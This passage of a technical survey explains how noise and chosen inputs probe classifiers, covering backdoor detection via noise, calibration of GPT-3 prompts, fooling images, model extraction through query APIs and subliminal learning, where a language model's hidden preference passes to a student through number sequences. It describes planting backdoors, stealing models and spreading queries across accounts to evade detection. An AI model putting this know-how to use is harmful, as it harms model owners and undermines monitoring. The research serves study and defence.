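| 50% | 500,000 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.82 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.45 |
| 99.99% | 999,900 | 0.01 |

If the classifier rarely assigns a label to noise images, too few images have that label to average. If it assigns a label to nearly all of them, the average for that label is almost the same as the average of all the noise.

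The derivation requires noise that is equally likely in every direction, such as independent Gaussian noise. If two pixels with weights of 1 and 0.1 were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the averages would have a ratio of 1 to 0.067 instead of 1 to 0.1. This error is small when many pixels contribute and none dominates. Correlated noise causes a larger problem because the averages then depend on the noise's correlations as well as the weights. Linear regression of the responses on the noise images corrects for this.

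The borders between a deep network's class regions bend, so there is no single weight vector to recover. Averaging the Gaussian noise inputs that the network assigns to a class gives the mean direction in which the class's border faces, weighted by how much noise lies near each part of the border. Real images lie elsewhere, where the border may face a different way.

### Noise averages from trained networks

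Borji and Lin averaged the noise images that their MNIST classifiers had assigned to each digit. The convolutional network's averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits, while those for logistic regression did not look like digits.

The researchers used the averages as templates to measure how much information they contained. They multiplied each test digit by the ten averages, pixel by pixel, and chose the label with the largest total. The table compares the results with those for two other sets of templates. Random guessing would score about 10%.

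| Templates | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| White noise averages, convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Structured noise averages, convolutional network | 35.5% |
| White noise averages, logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |

The convolutional network was 99.2% accurate, so its white noise templates can agree with its labels on at most 26.6% of the test digits. The templates look like digits but are a poor summary of how the network classifies them. Borji and Lin suggest that the resemblance may mean convolutional networks extract features the way human vision does. However, the logistic regression templates scored better despite being unrecognisable, which is a reason for caution about judging templates by eye.

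Rare labels may explain some of the difference between logistic regression's templates and its weights, because a template averaged from few noise images is still mostly random. The convolutional network's template for 8 has the opposite problem, because the network labelled most of the noise as 8. The average of all the noise equals the average of the templates weighted by each label's share, so the template for 8 must lie closer to that overall average than the combined average of the other nine labels does, and on the opposite side. When the researchers fed the templates back to the network, it gave each one the expected label except the template for 8, which it labelled as 2.

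The structured noise came from the Gabor wavelet mixtures described earlier, reduced to the 250 combinations that explained 96.1% of the variation in the wavelet mixtures of the training images. Fewer dimensions leave less randomness to average away. The researchers also drew noise from image generators they had trained on MNIST for only two passes through the data. About 100 samples of this noise were enough, compared with roughly 10,000 for white noise. However, noise that contains traces of digits will tend to produce averages that look like digits, whatever the network has learned.

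Structured noise did not help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 23.7% with white noise and 21.7% with structured noise. On ImageNet, the best templates, from ResNet152, reached 0.18% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. More than half of the classes had no template because no noise image received their labels.

Adding a template to an image tests whether the template influences the network. When the mixture was 20% real digit and 80% template, the network chose the template's digit 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When the average training image of that digit replaced the template, the network chose that digit 99% of the time.

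Spike-triggered averaging applies the same method to a single unit. In neuroscience, researchers average the stimuli that came just before a nerve cell fired. For an artificial unit with response $y_i$ to noise image $x_i$, the average is $\sum_i y_i x_i / \sum_i y_i$. Borji and Lin report that averaging over one million random patterns recovered the first-layer filters of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The derivation predicts this because a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels before its activation function. In deeper layers, the average is only a linear approximation to what the unit does.

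### Noise inside the network

Noise can also expose a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. Borji and Lin put a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of half the zeros in MNIST and relabelled those images as 1. The trained network worked almost perfectly on clean digits but classified every patched zero as 1. Its noise averages had a strong mark where the patch had been. They got similar results with a second patch on MNIST and with one on CIFAR-10.

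Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, look for backdoors by adding noise to the network's hidden activations instead of its input. Their method leaves the image and the weights alone and adds fresh Gaussian noise after every activation function:

$$\tilde{a}_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell\,\tilde{a}_{\ell-1} + b_\ell) + \sigma\,\xi_\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $\xi_\ell$ is random noise with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. They usually ran each image through the network 1,000 times and counted the labels.

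When $\sigma$ is large, the distribution of labels no longer depends on the image. To prove this, Ren and colleagues split the activations into a part that grows with the noise and a remainder that does not:

$$\tilde{a}_\ell = \sigma v_\ell + r_\ell(x)$$

In the first layer, $v_1 = \xi_1$ and $r_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1)$. In each later layer, the ReLU receives $\sigma W_\ell v_{\ell-1}$ plus the leftover term $d = W_\ell r_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the first part alone would give $\sigma\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell v_{\ell-1})$. Adding $d$ changes the output by at most the length of $d$. Therefore

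$$v_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell v_{\ell-1}) + \xi_\ell, \qquad \lVert r_\ell\rVert \leq \lVert W_\ell\rVert\,\lVert r_{\ell-1}\rVert + \lVert b_\ell\rVert$$

The image appears only in the remainder, whose limit does not depend on $\sigma$ as long as the images themselves are bounded.

If $U$ is the weight matrix of the output layer, the logits are $\sigma U v_L$ plus a term whose size never exceeds some constant $C$. If the largest entry of $U v_L$ exceeds the second largest by $\delta$, every image gets the same label once $\sigma > 2C/\delta$. With $C = 10$ and $\delta = 0.4$, this happens once $\sigma$ exceeds 50. A new draw of the noise may produce a different label, but over many draws, the fraction of draws that give each label approaches a value that depends only on the network and the kind of noise.

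The bounded remainder also includes the bias terms, so a preference that a network stores only in its biases would disappear at this noise level. The proof applies to ReLU networks but not directly to transformers, whose layer normalisation removes the scale of the activations.

Ren and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks on three combinations of architecture and dataset. Under strong activation noise, clean networks spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored networks predicted the attacker's target class in the vast majority of runs. The normalised entropy of the predicted labels, which is 1 for an even spread and 0 for a single label, was close to zero for the backdoored networks. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave almost the same label distributions at high strength.

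Adding strong noise to the input images did not reveal the target class in ten backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The predictions became independent of the image but did not concentrate on the target. In ten Inception networks trained on the same dataset, input noise made the predicted labels collapse onto a dominant class, while activation noise left them more varied.

The input noise in this comparison was effectively black-and-white, because the researchers clipped every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, and very strong noise puts nearly all values at one of those limits. The collapse onto one class is therefore consistent with the earlier averaging argument. The researchers also found that noise added to a single early layer gave more concentrated labels than noise added to a single late one. This fits the same argument, because noise that enters early passes through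 more layers that can average it out.

These results are consistent with the patch experiments of Borji and Lin. The classifier may rarely assign the target label to input noise, but the few noise images that receive it can still share the trigger's pattern. Averaging those images could then show where the trigger is, even if label shares do not show which class it leads to.

Activation noise is less reliable for other network architectures. In a small vision transformer with a backdoor, predictions first concentrated on the target class but spread out again as the noise increased. The concentration was also weaker in shallower convolutional networks. All the attacks used the default settings of one software toolbox, so none was designed to evade the test. The reported entropies are averages over networks, so they don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a clean network.

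Weak activation noise is more informative about real images than strong noise. Ren and colleagues define an image's escape noise as the smallest $\sigma$ at which its original label appears in no more than half of the runs. Average escape noise fell as they trained networks on a larger share of randomly assigned labels. It was also lower for images that other measures identify as unusual or memorised. Computing escape noise requires only one trained network, whereas the standard memorisation score requires many. Strong noise pushes the activations far from any that a photograph would produce, so the resulting label shares do not predict the network's errors on photographs.

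### Content-free inputs to language models

A language model can classify text without further training, through in-context learning. The user writes a prompt containing a few labelled examples and a new text, and a program compares the probabilities the model gives to label words such as "Positive" and "Negative". To find out which label the prompt itself favours, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, replaced the new text with a content-free string such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive.

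"Calibrate Before Use" traces GPT-3's preferences for certain labels to three sources. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and labels that are common words in ordinary text. When a prompt gave three positive examples followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of a balanced set of reviews negative. On a task with 14 equally common topics, the model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

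The correction divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the content-free input, then picks the largest result. Suppose the model rates a review 58% positive and 42% negative. The corrected scores are $0.58/0.618 = 0.94$ and $0.42/0.382 = 1.10$, so the label changes to negative. Dividing a probability by a constant is the same as subtracting a constant from its logit. The method therefore removes an estimate of the fixed part of the gap between logits, but does not change how strongly the model responds to the text.

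With no examples in the prompt, this correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on news topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. It made little difference where the model was already accurate, as on film reviews with eight examples (95.6% before and 95.3% after). The choice of content-free input also mattered, as Zhao and colleagues found on two tasks:

| Content-free input | Film reviews, one example | News topics, no examples |
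|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| A string of random letters | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| Average of "N/A", a mask symbol and empty text | 79.0% | 66.5% |

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a preference that "N/A" misses. They gave the language model GPT-J random English words and asked whether the text was hateful or neutral, and it favoured neither label. When they drew the random words from the tweets in the dataset instead, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. They measure this effect, which they call domain-label bias, as

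$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})\right|$$

where $y$ runs over the labels. If random English words gave exactly 0.5 for each label, the bias in this example would be 0.45.

Their correction has the same form as the earlier one but divides by the average probability over 20 random texts. Each text is made of words drawn from the unlabelled test data and is as long as the average real input. The table shows the effect on three Twitter tasks: detecting hate, irony and offensive language. The scores are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally. The best possible score is 100.

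| Model and prompt | No correction | Content-free inputs such as "N/A" | Random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight examples | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight examples | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Some of the random words come from hateful tweets, and a human reader might also find a jumble of such words hateful. The model's preference may therefore be a reasonable response to the words, and become a problem only when the model applies it to every tweet on the topic.

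Content-free inputs can also introduce bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. If "N/A" replaces both sentences, the two texts are identical, and the model leans towards "entailment". Both corrections failed on one such dataset, QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences. *Beyond Performance* (2024) compares the two corrections in Llama-2 models with another remedy, fine-tuning the model on 16 labelled examples.

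These experiments provide the most direct evidence that responses to meaningless inputs can predict mistakes on real ones, since removing the measured preference often raised accuracy on real text. The correction assumes that a meaningless input should get equal probability for each label. If 90% of the reviews were positive, a preference for "Positive" would be partly justified, and removing it could reduce accuracy. The models are several generations old, so current ones may have much smaller preferences.

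### Fooling images

Random inputs reveal little about a class if the network almost never assigns them to it, but a search can reveal more. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each class. At every step, the algorithm picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs it through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, the new image replaces it.

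One version of the search started with images of uniform noise and changed each pixel independently. In fewer than 50 generations, it found images for each of the ten digits that looked like static but that an MNIST network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The search was less successful on ImageNet, where the network AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had images with at least 99% confidence.

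A second version evolved formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes. The network's median confidence in these images reached 88.1% on ImageNet after only 5,000 generations. Many of the images contained something typical of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Removing some copies of a repeated element often reduced the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall structure.

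Some of these features are shared between networks. A second AlexNet, trained from different starting weights, gave the same label as the first to about 64% of the images evolved for either network. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, gave matching labels to only about 20%. A fooling image therefore depends partly on the training data and partly on the network used to evolve it.

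The researchers also added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. On MNIST, evolution still found images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also recognised 45 of 70 patterns that people had evolved on a website using the same kind of formulas, so it had learned to identify images made this way, but a different search might still fool it.

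Nguyen and colleagues attribute fooling images to how a classifier divides the input space, because the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. A fooling image proves that a confident region exists, but doesn't show how large the region is or how often the network misclassifies photographs. The search that produces the image selects only for a higher score, so a feature it finds may be one of many that the network uses on real images, or one that rarely occurs in them.

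### Overinterpretation

Another kind of designed input keeps some pixels of a real photograph and blanks the rest. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient input subsets, minimal sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence in its label above a threshold when all the others are blank. Their procedure repeatedly blanks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least. On average, fewer than 5% of an image's pixels were enough for CIFAR-10 networks to reach 99% confidence.

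They then kept only the 5% of pixels that lasted longest in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of 1,024. The table shows a ResNet-20's accuracy on these images and on images with a random 5% of pixels kept.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
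| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time. The network was slightly more confident about these pixels than about the full photographs. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. On random pixels, the network was 10.0% accurate, which is what it would get by giving every image the same label. Doing so would fit its response to other mostly blank images.

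The researchers conclude that the selected pixels are genuine statistical patterns in the dataset, because a second network could learn from them and label new images accurately. In MIT CSAIL's *Nonsense can make sense to machine learning models*, Carter likewise calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". But selecting the pixels may have added information. The first network chose them to support its own prediction, so their positions and colours could encode that prediction, and the second network could learn to decode it. That would explain why both networks had nearly the same accuracy.

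A test with other networks fits this concern. One ResNet-18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another, trained on the same full images from different starting weights, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different networks rely on different patterns, but the procedure could also be finding pixels that happen to work on one network when the rest of the image is blank. The result with random pixels does not have this problem, because no network was used to choose them. The 50.3% accuracy on those pixels shows that even a sparse, arbitrary sample contains a good deal of information about the class.

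On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often near the borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table. MIT CSAIL suggests using the method to check a self-driving car's stop sign detector. If the smallest sufficient subset of pixels shows a tree branch, the car might stop where there is no sign. That result would be a reason to test the detector on photographs of branches without signs, but it would not by itself prove that the detector fails on them, since a mostly blank image is also unlike anything in the training data.

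Within a single network, the method's results relate more clearly to real errors. Correctly classified photographs had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones, even though the network was less confident about the misclassified ones and lower confidence normally means that more pixels are needed to reach the same threshold. Blanking a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing enlarged the subsets. It reduced the ResNet-20's accuracy on clean photographs from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised its accuracy on corrupted ones from 69.4% to 75.5%.

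## Copying a classifier with random or chosen queries

Many companies keep a classifier's weights private but let customers send it inputs, called queries, over the internet and get back answers. Model extraction means using those answers to build a copy of the classifier. In simple cases, random queries are enough. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier on Amazon's service, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested.

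Someone might copy a classifier to avoid paying for each query. A copy also makes the original easier to attack, because adversarial examples built to fool the copy often fool the original too.

### What counts as a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish several aims in copying a classifier. A copy has high task accuracy if it labels real inputs correctly, and high fidelity if it gives the same labels as the original, including the wrong ones, on inputs from a stated distribution. If the original is 90% accurate, a copy that makes no errors has a fidelity of only 90%. The hardest realistic aim is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original agree on every possible input.

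Nobody can recover the exact weights of a ReLU network from its outputs, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged.

A service may answer a query with only the predicted label (hard-label access), the label and its confidence, the probabilities of the top few classes, the probabilities of all classes, or the logits.

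A copy of a classifier can agree with the original on most real images but on far less noise. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a Fashion-MNIST network on its answers to real images. Copies that had different starting weights and saw the training images in a different order agreed with the original on 93.4% of test images, but on only 60.2% of uniform random inputs. Matching both raised these figures only to 93.7% and 65.7%. Even 60% may overstate the similarity, because two unrelated networks that both gave one particular label to 77% of the noise would agree on about 60% of it by chance.

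### How much an answer reveals

When one label takes nearly all random inputs, another answer with that label tells the copier almost nothing. Information theory measures this with entropy, $H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of inputs that get label $k$. If a two-class classifier gives 99.9% of random inputs the same label,

$$H = -0.999 \log_2 0.999 - 0.001 \log_2 0.001 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

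If a two-class classifier gives the same label to 99.9% of queries, each hard-label answer carries at most 0.011 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for an even split. At that rate, 600,000 answers would carry less than 7,000 bits, or under one kilobyte. With ten classes, the limit rises to 0.015 bits if the other nine share the remaining 0.1% equally.

Targeted queries can locate a border between classes much more efficiently than random ones. If two inputs get different labels, the label of their midpoint shows which half of the line segment between them contains a border. Each query halves the segment and gives about one bit, so 20 queries locate a border to within a millionth of the original distance.

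Probabilities reveal more than labels because they vary even when the label does not. A two-class logistic regression with $d$ inputs gives class 1 the probability $p$, where

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

Every answer is therefore a linear equation in the $d$ weights and the bias. Random inputs almost always give independent equations, so $d + 1$ queries determine the classifier. Images of 784 pixels require 785 queries. The same number of hard labels, at 0.011 bits each, would carry only about 9 bits. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for models of this kind, and their copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one billionth.

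This depends on the precision of the answers. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places and the noise always gets a confidence above 99.5%, every answer is the same.

For a network with hidden layers, the equations are nonlinear, and the copier solves them approximately by training. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 weights and biases. Their copy agreed with the original on 94.3% of uniform random inputs after 1,112 random queries, and on 99.99% after 11,125. When they used only labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy small networks and logistic regression models with several classes.

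Random queries cannot reveal the weights of a ReLU unit that is off for every query, because the unit has no effect on the answers. Jagielski and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a network with $3k$ units per layer can have an output that is zero except on a fraction $p^{-k}$ of its inputs, where $p$ is the number of values a pixel can take. With 256 values and 30 units per layer, finding that region could take around $10^{24}$ queries. Trained networks are unlikely to be this extreme, but the result rules out any general guarantee that a reasonable number of queries will reveal all of a network's behavior.

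### Copying from noise alone

Roberts and colleagues tested whether noise is enough to copy a convolutional network that recognises real images. They assumed that the copier knew the network's architecture and received its probabilities for all ten classes. The copy had the same layers as the original, but without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. They trained it only on the original's answers to 600,000 Bernoulli images at ten brightness levels, and gave more weight to images with rare labels.

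| Dataset | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| KMNIST | 94.8% | 81.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| notMNIST | 88.6% | 10.5% |

The MNIST copy was trained without any images of digits, and the original had labelled only 198 of the noise images as 6. The copy must still have recognised more than half of the sixes in the test set, because about a tenth of the test digits are sixes and it misclassified only 4% of all test digits. The original's probabilities must have contained information about sixes even when 6 was not the most probable class.

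Rare labels may have mattered more on Fashion-MNIST, where only 12 noise images received the label "sneaker" and the copy labelled most sneakers and ankle boots as sandals. But varied labels on noise are not enough for a good copy. Of the four datasets, notMNIST had the most evenly spread labels, yet its copy was by far the worst and gave nearly every letter the same label.

Roberts and colleagues suggest using the ratio of the two accuracies to measure a dataset's complexity. The ratio is 0.97 for MNIST and 0.12 for notMNIST. However, it also depends on the noise, as they show in a smaller comparison on MNIST that used 60,000 images of each kind and 10 training passes instead of 50.

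| Noise | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 11.7% |
| Gaussian, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 68.8% |
| Gumbel, a skewed bell curve | 70.0% |
| Black or white with equal probability | 76.6% |
| Ising | 98.0% |

Ising noise comes from a model of magnetism. Every pixel is black or white, and its colour depends on the colours of its neighbours. With less training, 60,000 Ising images produced a better copy of the classifier than 600,000 images with independent pixels.

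The large fixed part of the response to uniform noise helps explain why that noise did worst. It does not explain the rest of the ranking, because Gaussian noise centred on zero should have the smallest contribution from brightness but did worse than black-and-white noise. Black-and-white noise may have been helped by its similarity to MNIST digits, which are also mostly black or white.

The Ising images mixed ten strengths of correlation, so their variety may have contributed to the result. Roberts and colleagues also trained a separate copy for each strength, from 0 (independent pixels) to 0.9, which isolates the effect of correlation better. The best copies came from a strength of 0.3 on MNIST, KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and from 0.8 on notMNIST. The failure on notMNIST may therefore be due more to the independent pixels than to the difficulty of the dataset. Convolutional filters respond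 to local patterns such as edges and strokes, and correlated noise probably contains more of the patterns that matter for real images.

### Choosing better queries

One alternative to noise is to search for informative inputs. Papernot and colleagues (2017) began with a few realistic images, trained a rough copy on the original's labels, and used the copy's gradients to make synthetic images closer to the copy's decision boundaries. Labels are least predictable there, so each label from the original carries more information. They needed only hard labels. They aimed for fidelity because they wanted adversarial examples that would also fool the original.

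Unrelated natural images are a simpler choice. In Knockoff Nets (2018), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz queried a classifier with photographs from a different source than its training data. Roberts and colleagues note that this could produce an accurate copy even when the copy had a different architecture. Photographs contain edges, textures and shapes that noise lacks, so they activate more of the features that the original classifier uses.

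Krishna and colleagues showed in 2020 that random sequences of words can work as queries for copying language models. Their copies started from a public pretrained language model, so they only had to learn the task from the answers. In data-free extraction, another network learns to generate inputs on which the copy and the original give different outputs. This method needs no natural data, but it usually needs many more queries.

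The most efficient queries are often ordinary inputs for the task. Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier the original classifier's training images without their labels. The copier queried the original on only a small sample of these images and learned from the rest using MixMatch, a method that can also learn from unlabelled images. The table compares their results with those from random inputs. The last column gives agreement with the original for the small networks and accuracy on real images for the others.

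| Queries | Original | Number of queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Networks with 20 hidden units | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% |
| Black-and-white noise | MNIST network, 99.0% accurate | 600,000 | 95.9% |
| Ising noise | MNIST network | 60,000 | 98.0% |
| Photographs of house numbers | SVHN network, 97.4% accurate | 250 | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 network, 95.8% accurate | 250 | 88.0% |
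| CIFAR-10 photographs | Same network | 4,000 | 93.3% |

All these copiers received probabilities. The table ranks the methods only roughly because the tasks differ in difficulty, but copying a CIFAR-10 classifier took far fewer queries than copying an MNIST one, even though CIFAR-10 is harder. Most of the saving came from the unlabelled images. Without them, a copy trained on the 250 queried CIFAR-10 photographs was 53.4% accurate.

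The approach also worked on a larger scale. Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 ImageNet photographs to query a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, and trained a copy on its outputs. The correct class was among the copy's top five predictions for 84.8% of test images, slightly above the 83.5% for the same architecture trained on the photographs' original labels but far below the original classifier's 97.2%.

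### Recovering weights from changes of slope

Training a copy rarely gives functional equivalence, even with plenty of data. For ReLU networks, a more exact approach uses the fact that the logits are piecewise linear. In a network with one hidden layer, a logit has the form

$$z(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

When $x$ crosses the surface where $w_i \cdot x + b_i = 0$, unit $i$ switches on or off, and the gradient of the logit changes by $a_i w_i$, which gives the direction of the unit's weight vector. For example, the function $3\max(0, 2t - 1)$ has slope 0 below $t = 0.5$ and slope 6 above it. The slope does not determine whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, but both choices give the same outputs.

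Jagielski and colleagues used such changes to recover networks with one hidden layer, and report that the number of queries is within a constant factor of the minimum. Counting unknowns gives a rough minimum. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights and biases, and each query returns 10 logits, so copying it takes at least about 8,000 queries. Their method requires logits in 64-bit precision and more inputs than hidden units.

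*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) likewise treats a network as a mathematical function that can be analysed without knowledge of machine learning. Later work extended this kind of recovery to networks that return only hard labels. Labels don't show the slopes of the logits, but the border between two classes is flat within each linear region and bends where a ReLU unit switches, so an attacker can still find the unit by querying near the border.

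Depth can make copying by training much harder. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks with random weights, a broad class of learning methods needs exponentially more examples as the number of layers grows. The class includes ordinary gradient descent but not the analysis of slopes. Trained networks, which the proof does not cover, may be easier to learn.

### Copying from the same starting weights

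Copying becomes much easier if the copy starts from the same weights as the original did before training. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an MNIST network that had three outputs in addition to the ten for digits. They trained a "teacher" to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a "student" with the same starting weights to match the teacher's three extra outputs on noise images. The student never saw digit images or the teacher's digit outputs, but it classified more than half of the test digits correctly, an effect the researchers call subliminal learning.

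A theorem of theirs explains the direction of the effect for one small step of training. Suppose the teacher starts at weights $\theta_0$ and takes the step $\Delta = -\eta \nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $L$ is its loss on digits and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the extra outputs on a noise image with respect to the weights. The teacher's extra outputs then change by about $J\Delta$. A student that reduces the squared difference from these outputs takes a step $\varepsilon J^{\top} J \Delta$, for some small $\varepsilon$. This changes its loss on digits by approximately

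$$\nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot \varepsilon J^{\top} J \Delta = -\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta} \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \leq 0$$

The digit loss therefore falls unless the teacher's step left the extra outputs on that image unchanged. The noise doesn't need to look like a digit, because the extra outputs on it only have to reflect some of the change in the shared weights. If the student started from different weights than the teacher, the difference between their outputs would also reflect that initial difference, and the argument would fail.

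Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 60,000 uniform noise images and 100 random seeds to study transfer over many training steps. The students' accuracy averaged 55.3% but ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. At each step, the researchers compared the direction that would match the teacher's extra outputs with the direction that would improve digit classification. The cosine between the two averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the shared component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs about as well as before but its accuracy fell to 10.1%, so the small alignment caused nearly all of the transfer.

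The copy that Roberts and colleagues trained on the same number of uniform noise images reached only 11.7%, even though it learned from all ten digit probabilities. The architectures and training also differed, so starting weights may not explain the whole gap.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that students reached 75.2% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. Updating only the hidden layer gave 73.1%, while updating only the weights of the extra outputs taught the student nothing about digits. Accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs grew from 1 to 10, then levelled off.

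Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that the student's hidden layers do not have to match the teacher's. They gave the student new random hidden layers but kept the teacher's output weights. With enough extra outputs, the student still learned to classify digits, even when it had a different number of layers from the teacher. When they replaced the student's digit output weights instead, accuracy stayed at chance. Those weights are not trained in the student, so they can map its features to the right digits only if they resemble the teacher's. This is compatible with the failure Li, Ying and colleagues observed, because choosing entirely new starting weights also changes the output layer.

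More noise images could partly make up for fewer extra outputs. With one extra output and a very large number of noise images, students reached about 83% accuracy, but with only 1,000 noise images per pass, adding extra outputs could not raise accuracy above about 29%.

The best kind of noise depended on the architecture. Li, Ying and colleagues found that a fully connected student learned more from Gaussian and uniform noise than from real MNIST images. They argue that independent pixels activate a wider range of hidden features. Brockers and colleagues had to use spatially correlated noise for convolutional students, because independent pixels did not reliably activate the filters. This fits the advantage that Roberts and colleagues found for Ising noise, also with a convolutional network.

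Someone copying a commercial classifier usually does not know its starting weights. But many classifiers begin as public pretrained models, and a copy that starts from the same model may share much of its network with the original.

Subliminal learning also occurs in language models. Li, Ying and colleagues gave a model a hidden preference for cats and fine-tuned a student on number sequences it had generated. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher. The rate was 63.1% when the prompts were random gibberish and 34.3% when they were medical questions. The researchers attribute the difference to the wider range of features that random prompts activate, but that does not obviously explain why numbers worked better than gibberish.

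*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but that it can also occur between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The mechanism is unsettled. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a fixed vector that training adds to the student's activations. This does not explain the MNIST experiment, where training only the biases left accuracy near 10%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights strengthened the effect, which suggests that meaningless details of the weights carry the signal. However, the paper tested only one way of adding the noise.

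### Defences that look for odd queries

Noise is easy for a service to recognise. A digit classifier could reject uniform noise by its average brightness alone. The service could also run an out-of-distribution detector and return no answer, or a misleading one, to queries the detector flags.

Unrelated photographs are harder to catch because detectors accept many of them, as Li, Lu and colleagues found with ImageNet models. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would reject one in twenty honest queries, and honest customers also send blurred or unusual images. If the copier has ordinary images for the task, as in the MixMatch experiments, the queries look normal individually.

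A service can also examine a customer's queries together. If a copier's queries score on average half a standard deviation higher than honest ones on some measure of oddness, one query provides almost no evidence, but the average of 100 independent queries would be five standard errors too high. The copier can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts. With four queries per account, each account's average would be only one standard error too high. Copiers who need only 250 queries leave little to analyse in any case.

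Training a classifier to give every class the same probability on noise, as in CEDA, can make its answers to noise queries less informative. The answers would be nearly identical, especially if the service rounded them. But this protects only against the kinds of noise used in training, and small differences in unrounded probabilities could still reveal information about the classifier.

Returning less information in response to every query has had mixed results. Tramèr and colleagues found that returning only the predicted class makes some attacks require many more queries but does not prevent them. In the ImageNet experiment of Jagielski and colleagues, returning only the five largest probabilities offered no protection. The copy's accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 84.8% when all 1,000 were returned.

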